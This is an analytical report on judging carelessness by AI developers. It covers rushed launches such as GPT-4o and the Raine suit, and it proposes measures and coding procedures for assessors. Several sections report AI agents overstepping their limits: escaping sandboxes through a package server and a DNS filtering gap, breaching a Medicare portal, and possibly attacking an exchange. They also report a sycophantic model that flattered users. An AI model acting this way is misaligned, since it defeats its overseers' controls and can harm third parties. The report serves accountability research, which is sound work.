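Suppose a company wants to check 10,000 of a model's answers for dangerous advice (the figures here are invented). Five people who each read 100 answers a day would need 20 working days. A second model could grade the answers overnight, and staff could check a sample of its grades the next day. This would cut testing time by about 90%, and the testing might be just as good.

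Other tests are much harder to speed up. Skilled attackers need time to learn how a new model responds, and testing whether a model helps people plan something dangerous requires human participants. Someone also has to interpret any surprising results. A company that has automated most of its tests may still be rushing if it allows only a few days for the rest.

A slow launch can be careless too. A company might leave a finished model untested for two months while staff negotiate prices and build an app. It would still satisfy a rule that set a minimum number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, and such a rule would encourage other companies to leave their models idle.

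### Four measures of haste

An assessor can learn much more from four measures together: the number of days between the final version and its release, the share of planned tests that staff had finished by the release, whether the company set the release date before it knew the results, and whether anyone overruled a safety reviewer's objection and, if so, what reasons they recorded.

The count of days should start at the last change to the model or its safeguards. This can make a careful company look hasty. If staff test a model for 58 days and then repair a small flaw two days before release, the count is only two days. As with checkpoints, the company should be able to rely on slow tests of the earlier version if its quick tests give the same results on both versions. It also helps to compare the days available with the length of the longest test. If an expert exercise takes 21 days and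 the company releases the model 7 days after starting it, the experts can't have finished.

The share of finished tests is the share of planned tests whose results someone has reviewed. A company can raise it to 100% by planning very little or by deleting unfinished tests. The assessor should therefore use the plan as it stood before the first results came in, and count a deleted test as unfinished unless staff recorded a good reason for dropping it. The assessor should count tests added later separately. Otherwise, a company that had finished 19 of 20 tests and responded to a worrying result by planning five more would see its share fall from 95% to 76%.

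Setting a launch date early is not careless in itself. Companies book venues and make commitments to customers, and they can usually postpone an event at modest cost. The assessor needs to know whether a bad test result could still have delayed the launch. The best evidence would be a document written before testing that lists which results would cause a delay. It also helps to know whether the company has ever postponed a launch because of a test.

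Objections need a narrow definition, because staff at any large company disagree about something before every launch. An objection should count if someone whose job includes approving the release recommends in writing that the company delay it or add a condition. Managers can overrule that person and still be careful, since reviewers are sometimes wrong, but before the release they should record reasons that address the objection. For example, if a reviewer objects that nobody has tested the model in long conversations, citing a competitor's launch date does not address the objection.

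### Two invented launches

Two invented companies, Cedar and Elm, show how the measures can conflict. Cedar releases its model 7 days after finishing it, with 19 of 20 planned tests complete. It waits for the results before setting a release date. Its safety reviewer objects to launching without the last test, which concerns images. A manager overrules her and writes that users won't be able to upload images until staff have run the test.

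Elm completes 8 of 20 tests in a 60-day testing period. It announced its release date before testing began, and its testers spend most of the 60 days on another product. Nobody asks a safety reviewer for an opinion.

| Measure | Cedar | Elm | Which launch looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from final version to release | 7 | 60 | Cedar |
| Planned tests finished | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | Elm |
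| Date fixed before results | No | Yes | Elm |
| Objection overruled | Yes, on recorded grounds that answer it | No, because nobody consulted a reviewer | Cedar on a simple count, Elm once the assessor reads the records |

If an assessor only counted the measures against each company, Elm and Cedar would tie at two each, even though Elm left twelve tests unfinished and Cedar left one that didn't yet matter. The measures therefore need different weights. The share of finished tests can also mislead, because Cedar would still score 95% if its missing test were the one for biological weapons. The plan should therefore mark in advance which tests are essential.

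Under a workable definition, a release would be rushed if the company launched before finishing an essential test or overruled a reviewer's objection without recording reasons that address it. A release date fixed early would be an indicator of negligence, while a short timeline would only be a reason to check the other criteria.

| Field | Definition of a release made with due time |
|---|---|
| Who | A frontier developer, for new models and for updates that noticeably change how a released model behaves |
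| Trigger | The company sets a release date or starts preparing a release, whichever comes first |
| Required act | Finish every essential test, list in advance the results that would delay the release, get a written yes or no from a named safety reviewer, and answer any objection in writing |
| Deadline | Before anyone outside the company, other than testers, gets access |
| Permitted exceptions | The company has switched off the feature that an unfinished test concerns; or the release is an urgent repair of a flaw that is harming users, and staff finish the tests within a week |
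| Evidence | The dated test plan, the log of versions and results, the first announcement of the date, and the reviewer's decision with any reply |

Elm breaks this rule and Cedar doesn't. The week allowed for urgent repairs is a judgment call, but without that exception a company would have to leave a harmful version in use while it tested the replacement.

### GPT-4o and the Raine case

The best-known allegation of haste concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had used the model for months, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims both negligence and strict liability for the product's design and for a failure to warn.

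The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May when he learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May. They allege, citing unnamed reports, that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They also quote an employee who said colleagues had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

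If these allegations are true, OpenAI fixed the date before it had the results, and its chief executive overruled objections. The complaint gives no recorded grounds for his decision. It is less informative on the other two measures, because cutting "months" to "one week" doesn't show how many planned tests staff finished. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, admitted that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". But a team can still finish every test on a squeezed schedule by working late.

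The complaint also alleges that OpenAI replaced its rules for conversations about self-harm on 8 May. If we count from the last change to the safeguards, the company had five days to test the new rules. That count could be unfair to OpenAI, because its staff may have been training and testing the model on those rules before the company published them.

*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit, repeats the allegation about a single week. Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened* describes a press report that OpenAI put heavy pressure on its safety team to rush the testing. The Raines also rely on press reports, so all three accounts may come from the same few employees, and an assessor shouldn't count them as separate evidence. According to Gizmodo, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the Raines expect to give a jury evidence that the safety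 team objected to the release. The team's messages from that month would be far better evidence than any of these accounts.

More time for testing might not have been enough. The Raines cite a comparison in the system card for GPT-5, a later model, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions when it first tested the model. If so, another two months of the same test would presumably have produced the same score. A longer schedule would have helped only if someone had used the time to recognize that the test didn't suit a product people talk to for hours.

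OpenAI's answer to the suit mostly concerns causation. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company said that Raine had earlier suicidal thoughts and had consulted other sources, and that ChatGPT had referred him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. These points don't settle whether the launch was rushed. A court could find that the launch was careless and still not blame it for Raine's death, because he died eleven months later and OpenAI had revised its rules again in February 2025.

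Altman defended OpenAI's general approach at a TED event in April 2025, in remarks that the Raines quote. He pointed to the company's track record and argued that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". This argument has some merit, since some failures appear only in use, as OpenAI later found with its long-running model. But it supports a small release that the company can quickly reverse better than it supports giving a new model to everyone at once.

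The Raine case was still undecided in late 2026. In February, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate twelve wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that the families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco.

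As in the Florida shooting suits, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. In its filings in the coordinated cases, the company calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the Raines' strict-liability claims could fail, and the length and quality of OpenAI's testing would become central.

### The report of shrinking test times

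The GPT-4o allegations concern one launch, but in April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) described a change in OpenAI's general practice. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and other testing groups only days to evaluate its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change reckless.

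Going from six months to one week cuts testing time by about 96%. Automation could explain much of that, and six months may be too long a baseline for a model that differs only slightly from the one before. But the report also described less thorough testing, with fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks that testers found. Automation doesn't explain those changes, which are more worrying than the shorter schedule. To judge a particular launch, an assessor would still need its test plan and a count of the tests that staff finished.

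When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published that update four days after the report, so it can't show how much time testers had before then.

### The update that flattered users

Later that month, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could raise safety concerns about mental health. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

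Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had indicated that the model seemed "slightly off". OpenAI published this admission itself, which makes it better evidence than an allegation in a lawsuit. The company had already conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "fell short".

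This may have been a case of poor judgment rather than haste. A company could take months over an update and still dismiss its testers' doubts. Only the measure on objections clearly applies, and even that fits imperfectly, because a tester who finds a model slightly off hasn't necessarily recommended a delay. If OpenAI had asked each tester for a written yes or no on the release, it would have known whether they were objecting. An assessor would also want to see the reasons managers recorded before 25 April, since an explanation written after the withdrawal can't show what they were thinking at the time.

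The testers were right, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI was careless to release the update. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. The testers' unease gave OpenAI little reason to stop this one if they had felt uneasy about all of them, but much better reason to wait if they had raised doubts only this time.

*OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (Constellation Research, 2025) reports that OpenAI concluded it should test for behaviour problems as it would for any other safety risk. That conclusion raises the standard for its later updates, whose test plans should now cover sycophancy. Releasing a similar update without finishing that test would be hard to excuse.

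### Launches that companies held back in 2026

Developers have since delayed or restricted several launches on safety grounds. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Ramakrishnan cites this delay as a possible example for competitors.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with selected organisations on 3 September, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model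 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of restraint, because OpenAI had a release date in mind and gave it up after seeing test results. The staged release of GPT-6 Astra is less impressive as a delay, since a few days leave little time to notice a problem and act on it. The lasting limit on who can use the model's hacking abilities is a more substantial precaution. By then, OpenAI had also paused some training after its agents escaped from tests, and Florida was suing it, so its conduct that month may not show how it would act under less pressure.

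### Whether routine releases get the same care

All three launches attracted a lot of attention, and a company has more to gain from restraint when people are watching. Holding back a famous model can reassure customers and regulators, and may advertise how powerful the model is, while delaying a minor update earns the company almost no credit. Yet a routine update can affect far more people than a flagship model that only selected organisations can use. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

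Restraint at a major launch is still some evidence of how carefully the company handles its other releases. It shows that the company has tests that can find reasons to stop a release and managers willing to act on the results. If the same people review routine updates, those updates probably get some of the same care. But a major launch can also take testers away from smaller ones, as happened at Elm, so that the smaller ones are tested less carefully.

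*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege it routinely rushes from one model release to the next without enough safety testing. OpenAI responded by listing its protections for young users, but didn't say how long it tests each release.

An assessor could investigate this by checking a random sample of routine releases. Suppose a company made 40 in a year and the assessor examined 10 (these figures are also invented). If 10 of the 40 were rushed, the chance of picking none of them would be under 4%, so finding none would be good evidence that fewer than 10 were rushed. The sample could still miss several rushed releases, but it would be much more informative than three famous launches. The assessor would have to draw the sample, because a company would naturally pick the releases it had handled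 best.

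## Defining a failure to act on warnings

A company can be careless about what it learns about a model even if it tests the model properly, secures it and releases it without haste. A warning can make an otherwise reasonable omission negligent because it changes what a reasonable developer would expect.

A warning raises the probability of the accident in Hand's formula. Suppose live monitoring of a series of tests would cost $1 million and would prevent an escape that does $100 million in damage (the figures are invented). If staff have good reason to put the chance of an escape at 0.1%, monitoring would save an expected $100,000, and they can reasonably do without it. Then a model gets out during a test and does no harm, and they revise the chance to 5%. Monitoring would now save an expected $5 million, so running the next series without it is negligent, even though the tests haven't changed.

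An assessor should judge detection and response separately, so that companies aren't rewarded for not looking for problems. The containment indicators already penalise a company for noticing an escape late, so its response time can be measured from when it notices. If a company searches its old records and finds ten forgotten incidents, it must then deal with them, but it hasn't yet failed to act on any.

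### What counts as a warning

Near misses, failed tests, staff objections and outside reports should count as warnings. In a near miss, a safeguard fails and only luck or another safeguard prevents serious harm. A test fails when its result crosses a limit the company set beforehand. A staff objection should be in writing and come from someone whose work covers the risk. An outside report should describe something the company can check.

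A warning must also be specific enough to act on. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026, claiming that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. He may be right, but Anthropic's engineers can't know from that claim which safeguard to fix. They would know if someone wrote, "An agent reached the internet through our package server on Tuesday," even if that person wasn't sure how the agent managed it.

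### When the company knows

One team can know about a problem while the managers who make the decisions don't, as with the team at OpenAI that saw agents reach the internet in late May. If only the managers' knowledge counted, a company would benefit from having teams that don't talk to each other.

A fairer rule would treat the company as knowing about an event two working days after any employee who runs, tests or secures its models sees it. An outside report would count from the day it reaches an address the company has published. Under this rule, OpenAI had known for more than five weeks when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. For a minor event, the duty can be as light as recording why it doesn't matter, so a large company whose staff see thousands of odd events wouldn't have to investigate them all.

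Establishing when a company learned of an incident can also clear it of ignoring a warning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an OpenAI model that uploaded a file to a public hosting service in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source. In April 2026, an agent uploaded files to the internet to share them with other agents. Financial Express dates the discovery of what appears to be the October case to 25 May 2026. If it is the same case, OpenAI didn't know about the first upload when the second one happened, and the fault lies in its monitoring.

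### Repairs, patches and recurrence

A patch blocks the route a model took last time, while a repair removes the weakness that made the route possible. In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw that had let agents take over its package server (a shared machine from which they could download software) and rebuilt the server. But the underlying weakness remained, because agents without internet access could still use a machine that had it. On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet by making the rebuilt server send requests for them, much as they had on 26 May.

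A patch is often the right first response because it is quick. But a company is careless if it treats the patch as the whole response and resumes the dangerous activity. To show that it has made a repair, a company should write down the cause in terms broad enough to cover routes nobody has tried yet, and then have people who didn't design the fix try to defeat it.

Replaying old failures is a useful but weaker test. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer of risky actions on records from the July incident and found that it would have flagged many of them. This shows that the reviewer can detect behaviour investigators already know about, but a new escape may look different.

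Outsiders can seldom inspect a repair, but they can often see whether the same kind of failure happens again. Recurrence should therefore be the main observable sign that a company hasn't acted on a warning. A sensible way to define "the same kind" is by the safeguard that failed, for example "a model without permission to use the internet reached an outside system", with the categories set before anyone looks at the record. Counting only repeats of the exact software bug would miss almost every recurrence, while treating all misbehaviour by a model as one kind would make every new failure a recurrence.

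The number of recurrences also depends on how many runs the company does. Suppose a developer has 12 escapes in a million test runs, makes a repair, and then has 3 in two million. The failure has recurred three times, but the rate has fallen from 12 per million to 1.5, which suggests the repair helped considerably.

A run of tests without failures can also make an ineffective repair look successful. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs on average and the repair does nothing, the company still has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures in its next 500 runs. It would need to do about 3,000 runs for the chance of seeing no failures to fall to 5%.

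If a problem recurs, the company should be presumed careless unless it can show otherwise. The definition below also covers how the company should respond before anything recurs.

| Field | Definition of an adequate response to a warning |
|---|---|
| Who | A frontier developer, for its own models and for tests that contractors run on them |
| Trigger | The company is taken to know of a near miss, failed test, staff objection or outside report that identifies a specific danger |
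| Required act | Stop any continuing danger and confirm that it has stopped; tell anyone outside who is affected; write down the cause; test the repair against new variants; have a named person approve the restart |
| Deadline | 30 minutes to stop a serious danger; one day to tell those affected; cause and repair before the same activity resumes |
| Permitted exceptions | Staff show that the warning is false and record why; or they resume a small, closely watched part of the activity to find the cause |
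| Evidence | Alert logs, copies of notices, the written cause, test results and the restart decision; recurrence within a year counts against the company unless it shows a tested repair and a lower rate |

The one-year period is a judgment call. A shorter period would excuse a company that runs a given kind of test only twice a year.

### The Medicare notification

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company told Services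 Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The delay in reporting is a failure to act on a warning. It is harder to excuse than the delay in noticing, which is a failure of monitoring, because by then OpenAI had the information that Services Australia needed.

In its email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability, so it had apparently stayed open for nearly five weeks after OpenAI recorded the breach, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it.

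On the public record, OpenAI's 29-day delay was careless. OpenAI could argue that it had an enormous backlog and had to check each case. It has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This could justify a delay of several days, but a short first warning didn't require a finished investigation, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found that company's credentials.

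Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's security team didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Although a developer can't control how quickly a victim reads its email, it can telephone if nobody replies within a day.

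On 16 September, OpenAI published a policy on disclosing such incidents, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. That would be a large improvement, since some of the incidents it published that day had been discovered 114 days earlier, on 25 May.

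However, complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable. A breach like the one in Australia would probably be one of these. It makes sense to delay publication until the victim has fixed the vulnerability, but that is no reason to delay a private warning, which should have its own short deadline.

### The escape of 20 September

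On 18 August, OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company designed the controls so that one compromised service alone would not give a model internet access. A month later, a model in training gained internet access despite these controls.

The model had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored collection of web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the model wrote code to query other search engines, but this attempt failed, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free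 sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that the model sent at least 20 questions, including one about the capital of France.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes and that someone stopped the run manually more than two hours later. California alleges in its suit against OpenAI that the company detected the behaviour within minutes and the run continued for two more hours (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The allegation is untested in court, but OpenAI's own report supports it.

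The 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August was in force by then. It covers alerts about a likely violation of a critical security boundary. A model reaching the internet from a closed environment seems to qualify, though OpenAI may have ranked the alert lower. If the rule applied, staff stopped the run at least an hour and a half late. The reviewer may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, which is why the definition above requires someone to confirm that the danger has stopped.

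Whether the escape itself resulted from carelessness is harder to judge. It was at least the third time since May that agents had reached the internet through a service meant to support their work. Security engineers have also known for decades that DNS can carry data out of a closed network, so the route was foreseeable. But OpenAI noticed within minutes, whereas in July it had taken eleven days, and the known consequences were trivial by comparison. OpenAI had also acted on the earlier warning, although its repair was incomplete.

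The escapes in June, July and September also began when an agent couldn't complete its task by the permitted means and looked for another way. In August, OpenAI said it was training models to stop safely when a task seemed impossible. The September model's training already penalised the behaviour. A penalty can only teach a model after it has misbehaved, so the network restrictions have to hold while the model is still learning. For the same reason, the September escape doesn't show that the training was useless.

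The full extent of that weekend's activity is uncertain. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about the possible attempt. If Transluce is right and OpenAI's monitors missed the attempt, the quick detection on 20 September would be much less reassuring.

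### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents. Much of it was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date of its largest planned RL run, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's pauses.

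| Developer | What it paused | Length | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied by project | Gradual; many projects involving its Astra model were still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, from late July | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | By 18 August |
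| OpenAI, July to August | Its largest planned RL run | Several weeks | 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Up to 11 days | 1 October, except for the model that escaped |
| Anthropic, reported 31 August | Outside hacking evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Date unclear |

These pauses count in the companies' favour because they required sacrifices. OpenAI reported substantial delays to its research and estimated that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the model use it monitors. OpenAI also acknowledged that the summer pause didn't halt all research. A partial pause is reasonable if it covers the dangerous work, and stopping everything could have delayed the repairs too.

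A pause is better evidence of care if it ends when the company has met a condition rather than after a set time. In September, OpenAI said it would not resume training until it had confirmed that the DNS gap was closed and had carried out more attacks on its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that, during those attacks, its agents escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors detecting them.

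OpenAI had also attacked its own defences before the August restart, but finding so many weaknesses in under two weeks suggests that those earlier tests were too light. A fair assessor should allow for a determined search nearly always finding something, but some of these weaknesses were errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services.

The wider pause was probably shorter than 11 days. That figure counts from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the run that had escaped, but the company decided on the wider pause only afterwards. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so outsiders learned of the decision three weeks too late to question it. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several further vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI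 told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

### Withdrawn promises

A company can withdraw a promise without having ignored a warning. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

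The case for this condition is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If a careful company stops and its less careful rivals don't, those rivals will build the most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, which fits this reasoning.

The argument against the condition is that the promise now applies only when a developer would lose fairly little by keeping it. At most one company can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the condition, at most one would ever have to pause. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a lead was significant. According to Financial Express, Sam Altman made a related criticism in September, when he objected to companies saying they would be responsible only if others were. Altman runs a competitor, OpenAI, whose own commitment also leaves it plenty of discretion.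 OpenAI promises to respond to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping, but it decides which risks are unacceptable.

Both companies had voluntarily paused some work by the end of August, which made the headline of the AI publication Transformer's account of Anthropic's change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), premature. But Anthropic's pause covered only part of its work, so it doesn't show what the company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while a rival caught up.

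Openly changing a commitment isn't careless in itself. Openness gives customers, regulators and employees a chance to object, and a company that could never revise its promises would make fewer of them. The change is an indicator of negligence if it comes when the old promise is about to apply, such as just after a model fails a test, and the company adds no comparable precaution. Anthropic's known breaches during testing began in April, after it had rewritten its commitment, so they aren't evidence that it made the change to escape a duty they had triggered. To rule out other triggers, an assessor would need the company's internal test results from the months before the rewrite.

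### What whistleblowers add

Outsiders can usually date a breach or a launch, but they seldom know when the company's staff first saw the danger. A whistleblower can supply that date, along with any objection staff raised and the manager's reply. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a message from late May could show whether the team that saw agents on the internet had asked anyone to stop the runs.

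An assessor should give more weight to documents than to memories, and to what an employee saw than to what colleagues told them. Employees who leave in anger may exaggerate, but their motives don't change the content of a dated message. The assessor should also ask for the surrounding messages, because someone may have given a good answer to an alarming line an hour later.

California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. OpenAI's general reply to the suit doesn't address that claim. Its September disclosure policy lets any employee flag a possible incident for review. These reports should create dated records, so an assessor could ask how many staff have filed, how many the company has investigated and how long each took.

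Suppression can be coded in grades:

- **Alleged:** someone has made the claim, but no document or finding supports it. This is a reason to investigate and counts for nothing in the verdict.
- **Built in:** a contract or policy penalises safety reports, for instance by taking shares from departing employees who criticise the company.
- **Documented:** records show that a manager punished someone for a report or told staff not to write concerns down.

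NPR's account supports only the grade "alleged" for OpenAI. At either of the higher grades, the assessor should record suppression as an indicator of negligence and stop treating staff silence as a sign that staff had no objections.

Employee departures can provide a clue when no document does. Suppose eight employees file safety reports and four of them leave within a year, while only 10% of comparable colleagues do (the figures are invented). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200 times. The gap could mean that the company pushed people out, but people who think their employer is careless are also more likely both to file a report and to resign. Exit interviews and the dates of any demotions would help distinguish between these explanations.

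## Gathering the evidence and checking that assessors agree

Most of the cases discussed so far became public because something went wrong or someone complained. They help show how a definition works, but not how often developers are careless or whether two people applying the same definition would reach the same verdict. To learn that, researchers have to apply the definitions to ordinary releases as well as famous ones, with more than one person assessing each release.

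### A procedure for coding releases

The researchers should publish the definitions and the weight of each indicator, with a date, before anyone reads the evidence. If they settle either after reading about a particular company, they can adjust it until that company passes or fails, perhaps without noticing.

Next, they list every new model and update released in a period, such as everything five developers released in 2026. Most entries will come from release notes and published lists of model versions. The list will miss many models that companies use only internally, so the results will mostly describe public releases.

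A third person then assembles a file on each release. It contains the safety framework in force at the time, the system card, test dates, any recorded objections and the company's answers to questions. The person assembling it leaves out everything that happened after the release, because people who know that harm followed tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was (hindsight bias). Hiding the company's name would help too, but experts would often guess it because there are so few frontier developers.

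Two assessors read each file separately and code the release as careless, not careless or not determinable. They use "not determinable" only when the verdict depends on undisclosed facts, not to avoid a hard case. They also write down the passage they relied on, which helps show why they disagreed. If both read the same page of the system card but disagreed about whether a test was "essential", the definition needs revising, but rewording it won't help if one of them overlooked the page.

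### Measuring agreement

Suppose assessors A and B code 40 releases and reach a verdict on all of them (the figures are invented).

| | B: careless | B: not careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: careless | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| A: not careless | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

Assessors A and B agree on 30 of the 40 releases, so their observed agreement is 0.75. But they would also agree fairly often by chance. A calls 40% of the releases careless and B calls 35% careless. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "careless" 14% of the time (0.40 × 0.35) and both would say "not careless" 39% of the time (0.60 × 0.65). Chance agreement is therefore 0.53.

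Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two assessors, corrects for this. It is the improvement over chance that the assessors achieved, divided by the largest improvement they could have achieved:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Statisticians often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though the label is only a convention. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 40 releases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.75.

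A kappa of 0.47 is good enough for a rough statement about the industry. Both assessors called 10 releases careless, and at least one of them called 20 careless, so a researcher could say that between a quarter and a half of releases meet the definition. It isn't good enough to accuse a company on one assessor's word, because B agreed with only 10 of A's 16 verdicts of careless. A regulator could reasonably investigate the 10 unanimous cases first, but shouldn't fine anyone based on these codes.

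Kappa can be low even when assessors nearly always agree, if carelessness is rare. Suppose two assessors review 40 releases. They agree that 1 was careless and 35 were not. They disagree about the remaining 4, with each assessor calling 2 of them careless. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would produce 86% agreement, so kappa is only 0.28. They agree well about which releases were fine but poorly about which were careless. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of counts as well as the kappa.

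The researchers also have to decide what to do with files coded "not determinable". Suppose the period had 50 releases, and A coded the ten missing from the first table "not determinable", while B coded five of them careless and five not careless. Kappa stays at 0.47 if the researchers drop those ten files, but falls to 0.31 if they keep them and treat "not determinable" as a third verdict. The lower figure is a better measure of agreement because it includes A and B's disagreement about how much evidence a verdict needs.

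The researchers can then revise the wording. Suppose seven of the ten disagreements in the first table were about whether a manager's reasons "address" a reviewer's objection. The researchers could require the reply to name the risk the reviewer raised and state what the company did about it. They would have to test the new wording on releases that neither assessor has seen, since the two will have discussed the old ones. If the assessors then agree on 34 of 40 new releases and kappa rises to about 0.68, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because with samples this small, chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. Even excellent agreement wouldn't prove the verdicts right, because both assessors could make the same mistake.

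### What existing scorecards have achieved

Several groups already score AI companies on safety. None set out to measure negligence, but their experience shows which parts of the procedure are difficult.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which included testing their models and protecting unreleased model weights. They broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

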